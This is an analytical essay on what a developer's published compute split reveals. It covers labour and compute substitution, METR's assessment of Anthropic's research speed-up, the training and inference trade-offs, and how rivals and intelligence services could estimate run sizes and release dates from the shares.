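Suppose the example developer spends $1 on agents for every $4 on experiments, leaving human staff aside. Its agents then improve until they do four times as much work per chip-hour, which cuts the price of their labour to a quarter. If σ is 2, agents are good substitutes for experiments, because careful thought can replace much testing, and the ratio rises to 4 to 4. If σ is 1, it stays at 1 to 4. If σ is 0.5, agents and experiments are complements, and the ratio falls to 1 to 8, because the additional ideas make chips for testing them scarcer. An overseer would be wrong to take this fall as a sign that the company had lost faith in its agents, because it happened as a result of their improvement.

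In the extreme case where every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, σ is zero. The split then reflects that technical requirement and hardly depends on managers' opinions.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company minimised its costs, and compared changes in compute per employee with changes in wages and chip prices. Their baseline model gave an estimate of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. A second model, which measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its biggest models, gave −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which makes them almost perfect complements.

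Both results come from the same 27 observations. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought many more of them, as they would if chips could substitute for researchers. But the biggest models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that experiments and researchers are complements.

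The weakest part of the study is its estimate of research compute, which a compute report would supply. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for it, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The later estimates by Denain and Wu imply that OpenAI's other R&D compute cost about nine times as much as its final runs that year. Using the wrong ratio does little harm if the true ratio stayed constant, because the method depends on relative changes. If the true ratio drifted, both of the study's estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the near-frontier one could be badly wrong.

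The answer matters for policy. Whitfill and Wu conclude that an explosive speed-up from better software alone is plausible if σ is above 1 and implausible if it is below 1. A cap on R&D compute would also do more to slow a company whose agents can't make progress without experiments. METR's interviews at Anthropic give some support to the view that compute and labor are complements. Tadepalli quotes one researcher who described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

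This reasoning also assumes that a developer can move its chips when its opinion changes, but often it can't do so quickly. Customers have contracts, a final training run holds its chips until it ends, and software written for one kind of chip may run badly on another. In the example developer's second quarter, experiments fell to 25% of compute because a final training run had taken the chips. If staff still cost $1.7 billion, labour's share of research spending rose from 55% to 67%, though the company had probably not changed its mind about the value of experiments.

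### The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration

METR's assessment of Anthropic set off a dispute over these assumptions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

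Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) puts the benchmark estimate behind that judgement at 1.9 times the earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about task difficulty. Lorica adds that it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

METR's subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up as of October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't retrace how METR arrived at 80%.

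Tadepalli objects that ruling out training compute does not rule out R&D compute. He starts from Greenblatt's formula, in which progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, if AI doubles the work that researchers get done and nothing else changes. An extra chip for experiments is then also worth 1.46 times as much, because there are more good ideas to test. The company adds chips until the last one is worth only what it costs, which in this formula happens when compute has also doubled. The extra compute contributes a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, so the speed of progress doubles overall.

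Tadepalli therefore divides the credit in the ratio of the exponents, 55 to 45. Of the 80% that METR attributed to AI, 44 percentage points go to AI and 36 to R&D compute. The remaining 20% comes from other causes.

Tadepalli's result needs more assumptions than the cost-minimising rule: a budget that can grow, a number of staff that can't grow as quickly, and a constant value for each unit of progress. A company with a fixed research budget would keep its spending at 55 to 45, so better AI would give it no reason to buy more chips. A growing budget is plausible at Anthropic, but its compute was already growing during the slower period, so only growth above the earlier trend can explain an acceleration. Nobody outside the company knows how large that extra growth was for R&D. Tadepalli's 44% is a deduction about what a rational company would have done, so it may differ from what Anthropic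 did.

Tadepalli tests several ways his estimate could be wrong. One is that chips become more expensive as a company takes more of them, since it has to buy them in a tight market or take them from customers and training. AI's share then rises, but it reaches 80% only if the cost of an extra chip goes up about 2.5 times each time the number of chips doubles. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when that cost quadruples with each doubling. Anthropic may also have moved its chips too slowly, but AI's share would reach 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be shocked by that, because he thinks leading developers obsess over compute allocation every month.

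METR's figure would also hold if labour's exponent were much higher, with a split such as 90 to 10. Tadepalli assesses this possibility using revealed preference. If companies spend on each input in proportion to its contribution, the exponents can be inferred from their accounts. Epoch AI's estimates show staff costing less than R&D compute, which would put labour's exponent below 0.55. But this comparison doesn't count agents' compute as labour, as it should. Doing so raised labour's share by 11 points at the example developer, so the accounts are weaker evidence against a high labour exponent than they seem.

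The 80% and 44% figures may be answers to different questions. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the extra compute because the chips became worth adding only once AI had made ideas easier to produce. That is reasonable for estimating how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI. Tadepalli's division is the better guide for deciding whether to cap R&D compute, because that decision depends on how fast Anthropic would move with the same AI and fewer chips.

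The attribution also matters for Anthropic, whose safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as a doubling of the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI and not faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the assessment, Anthropic announced in an amended share-offering filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

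Cotra's calculation shows how much the missing figure matters. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as software, so she reasons that doubling overall progress requires software to improve about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute are equally important and compute grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or about four to nine times. She raises the estimate to roughly ten because ideas get harder to find as a company uses up the easy ones. If experiment compute had grown in step with labour, a speed-up of two to three times would have been enough initially. Depending on how much R&D compute grew, the same doubling could therefore mean that AI made researchers three times as fast or ten times as fast.

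### Training against inference

The other large division in a report is between making models and running them. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a reason to expect the two to take comparable amounts of compute. A developer can often get answers of the same quality by using more compute for training and less for each answer, or by training with less and using more for each answer, for example by generating several and keeping the best. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times the training allows a tenth of the inference at the same performance, the total falls from 101 units to 20, split equally between the two.

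The exchange rate need not be one for one. Say that multiplying training by 10^β allows the developer to divide inference by 10^α. A small step in that direction adds to training costs in proportion to β times training, and saves inference costs in proportion to α times inference. The cheapest split is the one where these cancel:

Training ÷ inference = α ÷ β

The training share is therefore α ÷ (α + β). If ten times as much training compute cuts inference compute a hundredfold, the developer should put two thirds of the combined compute into training. Training or inference would exceed the other tenfold only if the tradeoff between them were extremely lopsided, and Epoch AI found no evidence that it is.

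Working backwards from a report is harder, because the reader has to decide what counts as training. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $0.5 billion on final training runs, $5 billion on all R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference. If only final runs count, the ratio of training to inference is 0.27, and OpenAI was acting as though ten times the training would save less than half the inference. If all R&D counts, the ratio is 2.8, and OpenAI was acting as though ten times the training would cut inference about 600-fold. Both ratios lie between 0.1 and 10, which counts as rough parity, so the prediction holds either way and reveals little about what OpenAI believed.

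A larger departure from parity would be more informative. A developer might put far more compute into training than inference because it expects many more customers. The model it trains now will serve next year's traffic, so if traffic quadruples by then, parity over the model's life would look like four to one in favor of training today. The company might also value the new model for something other than sales, such as doing the company's research.

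Heavy spending on inference could mean that the company has run out of known ways to reduce the compute that inference needs. Epoch AI considers this the most likely reason for training and inference spending to be unequal. It also mentions tighter memory limits in inference, errors in forecasting demand, and the falling price of compute, which favours later uses such as inference. A company that is short of chips and serves customers first would show much the same pattern.

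Smaller differences in shares may only reflect the techniques that a developer uses. Epoch AI reproduces a table of trade-offs that Villalobos and Atkinson compiled in 2023. Training a smaller model on extra data can save a factor of 10^0.7 in inference for 10^1.2 more training, which would put the best training share at about 37%. Generating many answers, when checking them takes little compute, can save a factor of 10^3 in training for 10^6 more inference, which would put the best share at about 67%. An outsider who sees a 50% training share can't tell which technique or mixture of techniques produced it.

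### Priorities without methods

A compute split is good evidence of broad priorities. The example developer used 65% of its compute for R&D and 30% for customers in the first quarter, and no plausible error in chip conversion or job labels would reverse that order. The order within R&D is less certain. Experiments used 40% of compute and agents used 10%, but agents started half of the experiments, and counting that half as agent compute would put agents ahead, 30% to 20%.

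The split reveals almost nothing about which methods a developer is trying. According to Denain and Wu, R&D compute even covers whole models that the company never releases. The example developer's 400,000 H100-equivalents could be running four experiments on 100,000 chips each or 400 on 1,000 each. The experiments could all test a new model design, or a new way of training the old one.

Whitfill and Wu's second model shows how much an undisclosed difference in method can matter. The model multiplies the number of experiments a developer could run at the size of a final training run by a factor for how well the developer can predict large runs from small ones. The example developer has four times as much compute for experiments as for final training, so it can run four full-size tests. If it can get reliable answers from runs a thousandth of that size, it can run 4,000. A rival with the same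 fleet and shares but without that skill would report the same figures.

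## Reading training runs and release dates from changes in the shares

Two consecutive reports often show whether a developer trains only small models or is between large runs, which a single report can't show. Between the example developer's first and second quarters, final training rose from 10% of compute to 25%, experiments fell from 40% to 25%, and no other use moved by more than two points. This is the usual sign of a large run starting, because the run has to take chips from other uses and experiments are the easiest to interrupt. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explaining that developers experiment first because they want to be sure they have the right algorithms before they commit a large amount of compute to one run.

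### The size of the run

A reader who knows the developer's total compute can turn the share into a number of operations:

Operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

A quarter of the example developer's fleet, or 250,000 H100-equivalents, could do about 6.8 × 10²⁶ operations in ninety days (about 7.8 million seconds). This assumes that an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that utilisation is 35%, the top of Denain and Wu's plausible range for ordinary training. The total is 32 times Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4 and about twice its estimate for training xAI's Grok 3.

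The reader doesn't need to know how many chips the run used at once. A run on 250,000 chips for the whole quarter and a run on 500,000 chips for half of it both average a 25% share and use about 540 million chip-hours. The reader still can't be sure how much of the category belongs to the new run, whether the run continues past the end of the quarter, or how hard the chips worked. The formula multiplies its factors, so a 20% error in any one of them produces a 20% error in the answer.

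| Factor | Value used above | Alternative | Operations with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on the new run | 250,000 | 150,000, if the first quarter's 10% was for other models still in training | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Length | 90 days | 165 days, the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Utilisation | 35% | 15%, the bottom of Denain and Wu's range | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Peak speed | 10¹⁵ per second | 2 × 10¹⁵, if the run uses less precise 8-bit arithmetic | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |

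Meta's Llama 3.1-405B provides a check on the utilisation figure. Meta trained it on 16,000 H100s for 89 days, which at full speed could have performed about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Training took 3.8 × 10²⁵, so utilisation was about 31%. Using that rate would lower the estimate for the example run to 6.0 × 10²⁶ operations.

Errors in different factors partly cancel if they are independent. Suppose the number of chips could be off by a factor of 1.3, the length of the run by 1.4 and the utilisation by 1.5. If all three erred in the same direction, the estimate would be off by a factor of 2.7. Combining them as independent errors (adding the squares of their logarithms) gives a factor of about 1.8, or a range from 3.8 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁷. That range is narrow enough to place the model well above GPT-4 in training compute, but too wide to rank the run confidently against a competitor's of similar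 size.

Runs this large now exist. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the number of Grace Blackwell chips behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 100,000, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). Epoch AI counts each of the common GB200 version as 2.53 H100s, so 100,000 of them are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. But OpenAI's fleet is larger than the example developer's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and expects the fleet to more than triple during 2026. If the fleet was around 3 million by midyear, a run like Astra's would have taken about 8% of it, so the jump in share would be smaller than in the example and easier to mistake for noise.

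### The release window

The release date depends on when the run ends and how long the developer then takes to prepare the model. Run lengths used to be fairly regular, at 95 days for GPT-4, 89 for Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for Grok 3, but they are getting longer. Epoch AI finds that training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, run length would grow from 90 days in early 2025 to about 160 days by late 2026.

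There is also a limit to how long a training run is worth continuing. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold each year and that chips do 1.35 times as much for the same money, so a dollar buys about four times as much effective compute each year. A run can't use improvements made after it starts, so a developer with a fixed finishing date gains by starting later, until the lost training time outweighs the improvements. In the simplest version of this calculation, the best length in years is 1 ÷ ln(3 × 1.35), or 0.71, which is about 8.6 months. That matches Epoch AI's median estimate, which has a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, to ninefold a year, the limit would fall below five months. Faster research would then make release dates easier to predict, at least as far as training time is concerned.

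The preparation time between training and release is harder to guess. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022 and launched in March 2023, after what he calls a "six-month delay". OpenAI delayed partly to build and test its systems for serving customers, which it did by launching ChatGPT with an older model. Anyone who had spotted the run in mid-2022 and allowed a month for preparation would have predicted a release date about six months too early.

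Suppose the example developer's run began on 1 April and lasts 90 to 165 days, so it ends between 30 June and 13 September. If preparing the model for release then takes one to seven months, the release falls between the end of July and the middle of the following April. The third-quarter report would narrow this range. If final training's share dropped back to 10%, the run probably ended around 30 June, and the latest release date would be the end of January. The fortnightly reports that Dean and Larsen propose would date the start and end of the run to within about two weeks, though a long delay in publishing them would leave much less warning of the release.

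Safety test results can delay a model's release after training has finished. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add testing after it determined that the model's hacking abilities could reach the company's "critical" threshold. Compute figures from before those tests could not have predicted the delay. Reporting evaluation compute separately, as in Chan and colleagues' Metric 12, might at least show when testing had begun.

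### How outsiders estimate the total

If a developer publishes only percentages, a reader needs another source for the size of the fleet. The simplest method divides spending by the price of a chip-hour:

Fleet = spending ÷ (price per chip-hour × hours in the period)

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026. At $2 per H100-hour over the quarter's 2,208 hours, that implies about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

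The price is the weak assumption in this estimate. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of that compute under short-term commitments, which the company says cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. In another recent deal, according to Epoch AI's figures, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100-equivalents from October, or about $4.50 an hour for each. If Anthropic paid that rate for the short-term half of its compute and $2 for the rest, its fleet was about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If it paid $4.50 for everything, the fleet was about 1 million.

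Anthropic's long-term price could also be well below $2 per H100-equivalent hour. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would cost about $21 billion a year at $2 an hour. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion in all of 2025. Much of the gap could be due to capacity that arrived late in the year, and some to Anthropic's use of cheaper Google and Amazon chips. Spending will also become a poorer guide to compute as Anthropic leases more equipment directly, because its accounts spread those costs over several years.

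OpenAI's disclosed power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, provides an independent estimate of its computing capacity. Including its share of server power and overheads, an H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts. A Grace Blackwell chip draws 2.09 kilowatts and does 2.53 times as much work as an H100. OpenAI's power capacity could therefore supply 1.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100, or 2.3 million if every chip were a Grace Blackwell. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix follows Nvidia's sales, with a delay for installation, and estimates 1.74 million. Its estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending is 1.64 million. The agreement is reassuring, although the two methods differed by about a third for the end of 2024.

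Epoch AI gives a range as well as a central estimate for each developer, using the same kind of repeated calculation as Denain and Wu. These are its figures for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | High end ÷ low end | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.8 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 | Google's chips, and a rough guess at DeepMind's share |
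| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 | Meta's chips, and a rough guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 1.3 | SpaceX's statements about its data centres |

Publishing shares while hiding the total protects some developers more than others, depending on how well outsiders can estimate the total. SpaceXAI would hide almost nothing, because outsiders already know its total to within about 25%. DeepMind would hide more, because it shares Google's chips with advertising, search and cloud customers, and outsiders can't see how the chips are divided. The estimated range for Anthropic's total depends on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, so it may reflect OpenAI's wish to look bigger.

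These estimates also go out of date quickly. Josh You finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If compute grew as fast as spending, a nine-month-old estimate of Anthropic's fleet would be too low by a factor of almost three.

### Capacity contracted for later years

Contracts give earlier notice than any change in the shares. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) write in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The contracts it signs in late 2026 are therefore a rough guide to its capacity from late 2027 to mid-2028.

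Some of these contracts are public. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts. Even at the efficiency of Amazon's older Trainium2 chips, 5 gigawatts of equipment would supply about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, more than three times Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. Deliveries under Anthropic's $63 billion lease of Broadcom chips start in 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the company's amended share-offering filing lists $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments in all.

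Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, at least five times the company's capacity at the end of 2025. Huang also mentioned OpenAI's plans to bring 400,000 chips online for whatever follows Astra. That is about a million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI used them all for one 90-day run at 35% utilisation, the run would reach about 2.8 × 10²⁷ operations, four times the size of the example run.

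Contracted capacity limits the size of the next training run, but the developer can later decide to use the chips to serve customers instead, and a contract for "up to" 5 gigawatts may deliver less. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic's filing doesn't disclose how much of its contracted capacity has arrived or is in use. Financing could also fail, though Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that this is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Contracts are most useful when read alongside the shares. If a developer's fleet triples and its R&D share holds steady, its research compute triples too, and a reader who knows the contracts can see this coming a year in advance.

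### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and longer answers

The shares may also change because the developer's training method has changed. Final training consists mainly of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it, and post-training, in which developers adjust the model's behaviour, increasingly through reinforcement learning. A report with a separate line for each stage would show compute moving from one to the other. The example developer reports a single line for final training, which would show such a move only indirectly and could easily mislead.

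OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although every earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to advances in post-training. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for training models to reason then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, while requiring only a hundredth of the additional compute.

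Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a hypothetical model that took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give the same performance after only $20 million of pre-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time. Epoch AI thinks pressure from Anthropic, whose models were beating OpenAI's at coding, led OpenAI to push post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

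OpenAI's total R&D compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If its final runs cost half as much in 2025 as in 2024, their share of R&D compute would have fallen from about 10% to under 3%. OpenAI was spending almost twice as much on research, much of it on experiments with new techniques, but a reader who saw only the falling share might have taken it as a slowdown or a loss of faith in large runs.

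Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that the dip would be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon rival pre-training, and after that every further increase would be expensive. It expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since called GPT-6 Astra its largest training run, so the prediction was correct. Astra used the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s, compared with an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 for GPT-4.5.

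It's still unclear how OpenAI divided Astra's compute between the training stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and Brockman declined to discuss the details when Stratechery asked whether the model involved new pre-training. Outsiders know how many chips Astra used but little about how it was trained, so the number of operations is also uncertain. At 35% utilisation, the chips would have needed about 130 days to reach 10²⁷ operations, but reinforcement learning uses chips far less fully, so a run with a lot of it would have taken much longer.

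Letting a model reason for longer before it answers would raise the customer share, but so would gaining more customers. Separating the two requires the number of tokens processed, because compute per token and tokens per request reflect how the model is working, while the number of requests reflects demand. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic's filing gives no token volumes. The higher price of short-term compute is enough to explain why the company's revenue for each dollar of compute fell from just over $2 to $1.72 in the third quarter, so the fall need not reflect a move to longer answers.

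### False signals

A rise in final training's share of compute doesn't always lead to a release. Meta's largest disclosed run of 2025 was for Llama 4 Behemoth, a model it never released. A prediction of that run's size could also have been wrong, because Meta had announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models but used only 32,000 for Behemoth. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI probably meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5. In that case, someone who had spotted the run and correctly judged its size would still have predicted the wrong product.

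Failed runs cause a similar error. Suppose the example developer's run failed after 30 days and its engineers restarted it from the beginning. The second-quarter report would still show 25%, but only 60 days of training would have gone into the final model. The reader would estimate 6.8 × 10²⁶ operations for a model that had received 4.5 × 10²⁶.

Several jobs may also share one cluster. The example developer's 250,000 chips could be training one large model or five smaller ones, and the share would be the same. The share also depends on which compute the developer counts. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025 was in computers that Amazon, Google and Microsoft ran to sell Anthropic's models. If a developer stopped counting a similar 10% of its compute, a final training share of 25% would rise to almost 28% with no change in training.

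Customer demand varies with working hours and the calendar. If demand at the example developer dropped by a sixth over a holiday, the customer share would fall from 30% to 25%. The spare chips might go to whichever training job was ready, raising final training from 10% to 15% without any new plan. During a shortage, the customer share measures how many chips the developer is willing to give its customers, and demand could be much higher. Kim (2026), in *The great compute crunch*, describes heavy users in April running into limits after a few prompts and rearranging their workdays around peak hours.

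A growing fleet can make a run seem to have ended when it hasn't. Suppose the example developer keeps 250,000 chips on its run while its fleet grows at OpenAI's threefold yearly rate. After one quarter the fleet is about 1.3 million chips, and final training's share has fallen from 25% to 19% although the run still uses the same number of chips. At Anthropic's fourfold rate, the share would fall to less than 18%. Multiplying each share by an up-to-date estimate of the fleet avoids this mistake, but any errors in that estimate will carry over into the conclusion.

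## What rivals and intelligence services gain

A forecast of a model's size or release date harms its developer only if a reader acts on it. A rival has to decide how to use its own chips, how much exploratory research to do, when to launch and which customers to pursue. An intelligence service advises its government on how far ahead a foreign developer is, when and where to spy, and how many chips to buy or block. Knowing the developer's compute split would improve some of these decisions much more than others.

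### Copying a split that seems to work

A rival that sees the example developer pull ahead may be tempted to copy its allocation. Greenblatt's formula, under which research is fastest when 55% of the budget goes to labour, gives a rough estimate of the gain. A rival that spends 45% on labour would progress about 2% faster if it moved to the best split. The gain is 9% for a rival that spends 35% on labour, and 35% for one that spends 20%.

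Copying therefore helps mainly a company that has made a large mistake. The compute shares alone may not help it find the mistake, because they leave out staff pay. A rival with a different wage bill would need a different compute split to spend 55% on labour.

Changes in compute allocation over time could be more useful to a rival. A company that wants to match Anthropic's recent speed-up has to choose between buying chips and building better agents. A year of Anthropic's R&D compute figures would help the company choose, and would also help an overseer decide between METR's and Tadepalli's accounts of the speed-up.

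### Letting others pay for the exploration

A frontier developer has many plausible directions to try and has to pay for the failures. Denain and Wu list several ways a follower can avoid much of that cost. It can pick up ideas from publications and rumours, train on a leading model's outputs, or study the model's behaviour for clues to how its developer built it. It can also simply learn that something is possible and concentrate on that.

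Suppose a leader spends $9 on exploration for every $1 on final training runs, roughly OpenAI's ratio in 2024. A follower that skips two thirds of the exploration spends $4 where the leader spent $10. Final runs then account for 25% of the follower's R&D compute, compared with 10% of the leader's.

If followers do save in this way, their final-run shares should be higher. MiniMax fits, with a share more than twice OpenAI's. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of large-scale distillation, which means training on the answers of another developer's model, and counted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. One of its models often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu give this little weight, since the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web. They call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only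 three companies, with wide error margins on each.

Some Chinese researchers describe their own work in a similar way. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates a discussion at a Beijing summit on 10 January. One speaker, Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thought that Chinese teams could work out a proven technique within months, but that they preferred to avoid problems nobody knew to be solvable, such as long-term memory.

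Such a team would gain a little from a compute split, because it could guess that the leader has found something worth scaling up, but not what that is. Developers often reveal far more in other ways. At the same summit Yang Zhilin, founder of the Chinese developer Moonshot, gave details that a follower could use right away. He described how his team had doubled its training efficiency with Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters), and kept a trillion-parameter run stable.

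### Launch dates, customers and suppliers

The split could also help a rival time its own launch. A rival with a nearly finished model may want to release it before the example developer's, or train it longer if there is time. But the second-quarter report narrows the release date only to a window of more than eight months, so a rival would probably learn more from companies that test early versions of the developer's model.

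A shortage of customer capacity is easier to exploit. If the example developer's fleet stays at 1 million H100-equivalents, the fall in the customer share from 30% to 28% reduces the capacity serving customers from 300,000 to 280,000. If demand by then requires 330,000, the developer could serve only about 85% of it, and a rival with spare chips could offer guaranteed capacity to the developer's largest customers.

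The rival would hear of the shortage anyway, since customers complain when they hit limits. The report would also help it estimate how long the shortage might last. If a final training run is using the chips, the shortage may not ease until the run ends, so the rival could offer customers contracts for that period.

Suppliers could also use this information. A cloud company that knows a developer is short of chips in the middle of a large run can demand a higher price. Some suppliers are also rivals. Google rents chips to Anthropic and develops competing models, and it already knows how much capacity Anthropic rents from it. But each supplier sees only its own part of a developer's fleet, so a company-wide split would still give it new information.

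### Judging a lead from abroad

Intelligence services have gained a lot from routine production data before. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured equipment. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) compared their estimates with German records. For June 1941, the statisticians estimated 244 tanks and conventional intelligence estimated 1,550, while the records showed 271.

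The serial numbers were valuable because the other sources were so bad. Outside estimates of a developer's total compute, such as Epoch AI's, are much better than those sources were, so an official total would add little. How a developer divides that total is much harder to estimate from outside.

How developers divide compute between research and delivery can considerably change a judgement about a lead. At the Beijing summit, Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said he thought American compute might exceed Chinese compute by one to two orders of magnitude. He added that "a huge amount of their compute is invested into next-generation research", while meeting delivery requirements took the vast majority of Qwen's.

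Suppose a Chinese developer has 100,000 H100-equivalents and uses 80% of them to serve customers. The example developer has ten times as many chips in total, but about 32 times as many for R&D (650,000 against 20,000). Under Greenblatt's formula, with equal labour, the tenfold gap would make the example developer's software progress 2.8 times as fast, and the 32-fold gap would make it 4.8 times as fast. The real difference would be smaller because followers can copy, but an intelligence service that knew only the totals would still underestimate it.

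Lin gave no figures or sources, and he may have had a political purpose. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) cites an analyst who suggested that the speakers were lobbying Beijing to let them buy powerful Nvidia chips. Business Today's *'Stretched thin'* (2026) reports that Lin saw a less than 20% chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs in the next three to five years.

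His remark also gave foreign governments a rough idea of how Alibaba divides its compute, which bears on export controls. Selling China chips that are good only for serving customers could still free other chips for research. If the invented Chinese developer bought 40,000 H100-equivalents of such chips and its customer demand stayed the same, it could move 40,000 of its other chips to research, tripling its R&D compute from 20,000 to 60,000.

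The split could also affect a government's choice between chips and espionage. If a foreign developer's lead comes with a very large experiment budget, a government trying to catch up has reason to buy or rent more chips. If the developer leads with a modest budget, its methods are probably better, and stealing them becomes more attractive. The example developer's second-quarter run would also give planners a target. A fleet of 100,000 chips would need about 225 days to match it, compared with 90 days for the developer's 250,000.

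An intelligence service might use changes in compute shares to time its spying. Notes on which experiments succeeded are most useful before a competitor commits to its own final training run. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are most valuable between the end of training and release, when nobody outside the company can use the model. A drop in the share of compute used for final training suggests that this period has begun. Company-wide shares don't reveal which data centre holds the weights, but shares broken down by site might.

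An intelligence service that can steal a model's weights may well be able to read the developer's internal accounts too, in which case it would learn nothing from the report. Services without that access and companies that obey the law would gain the most.

### What Anthropic kept out of METR's assessment

Anthropic's dealings with METR are some direct evidence of how much a developer values such information. Brinsa says METR had access from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included training compute in each domain, metrics on pre-training and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts of a future model's metrics.

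Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, but METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR still found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

The public can't tell whether the compute figures were redacted, but Mowshowitz points out that METR's analysis of bottlenecks was. Such an analysis would help a rival decide whether to spend additional money on chips, staff or better agents.

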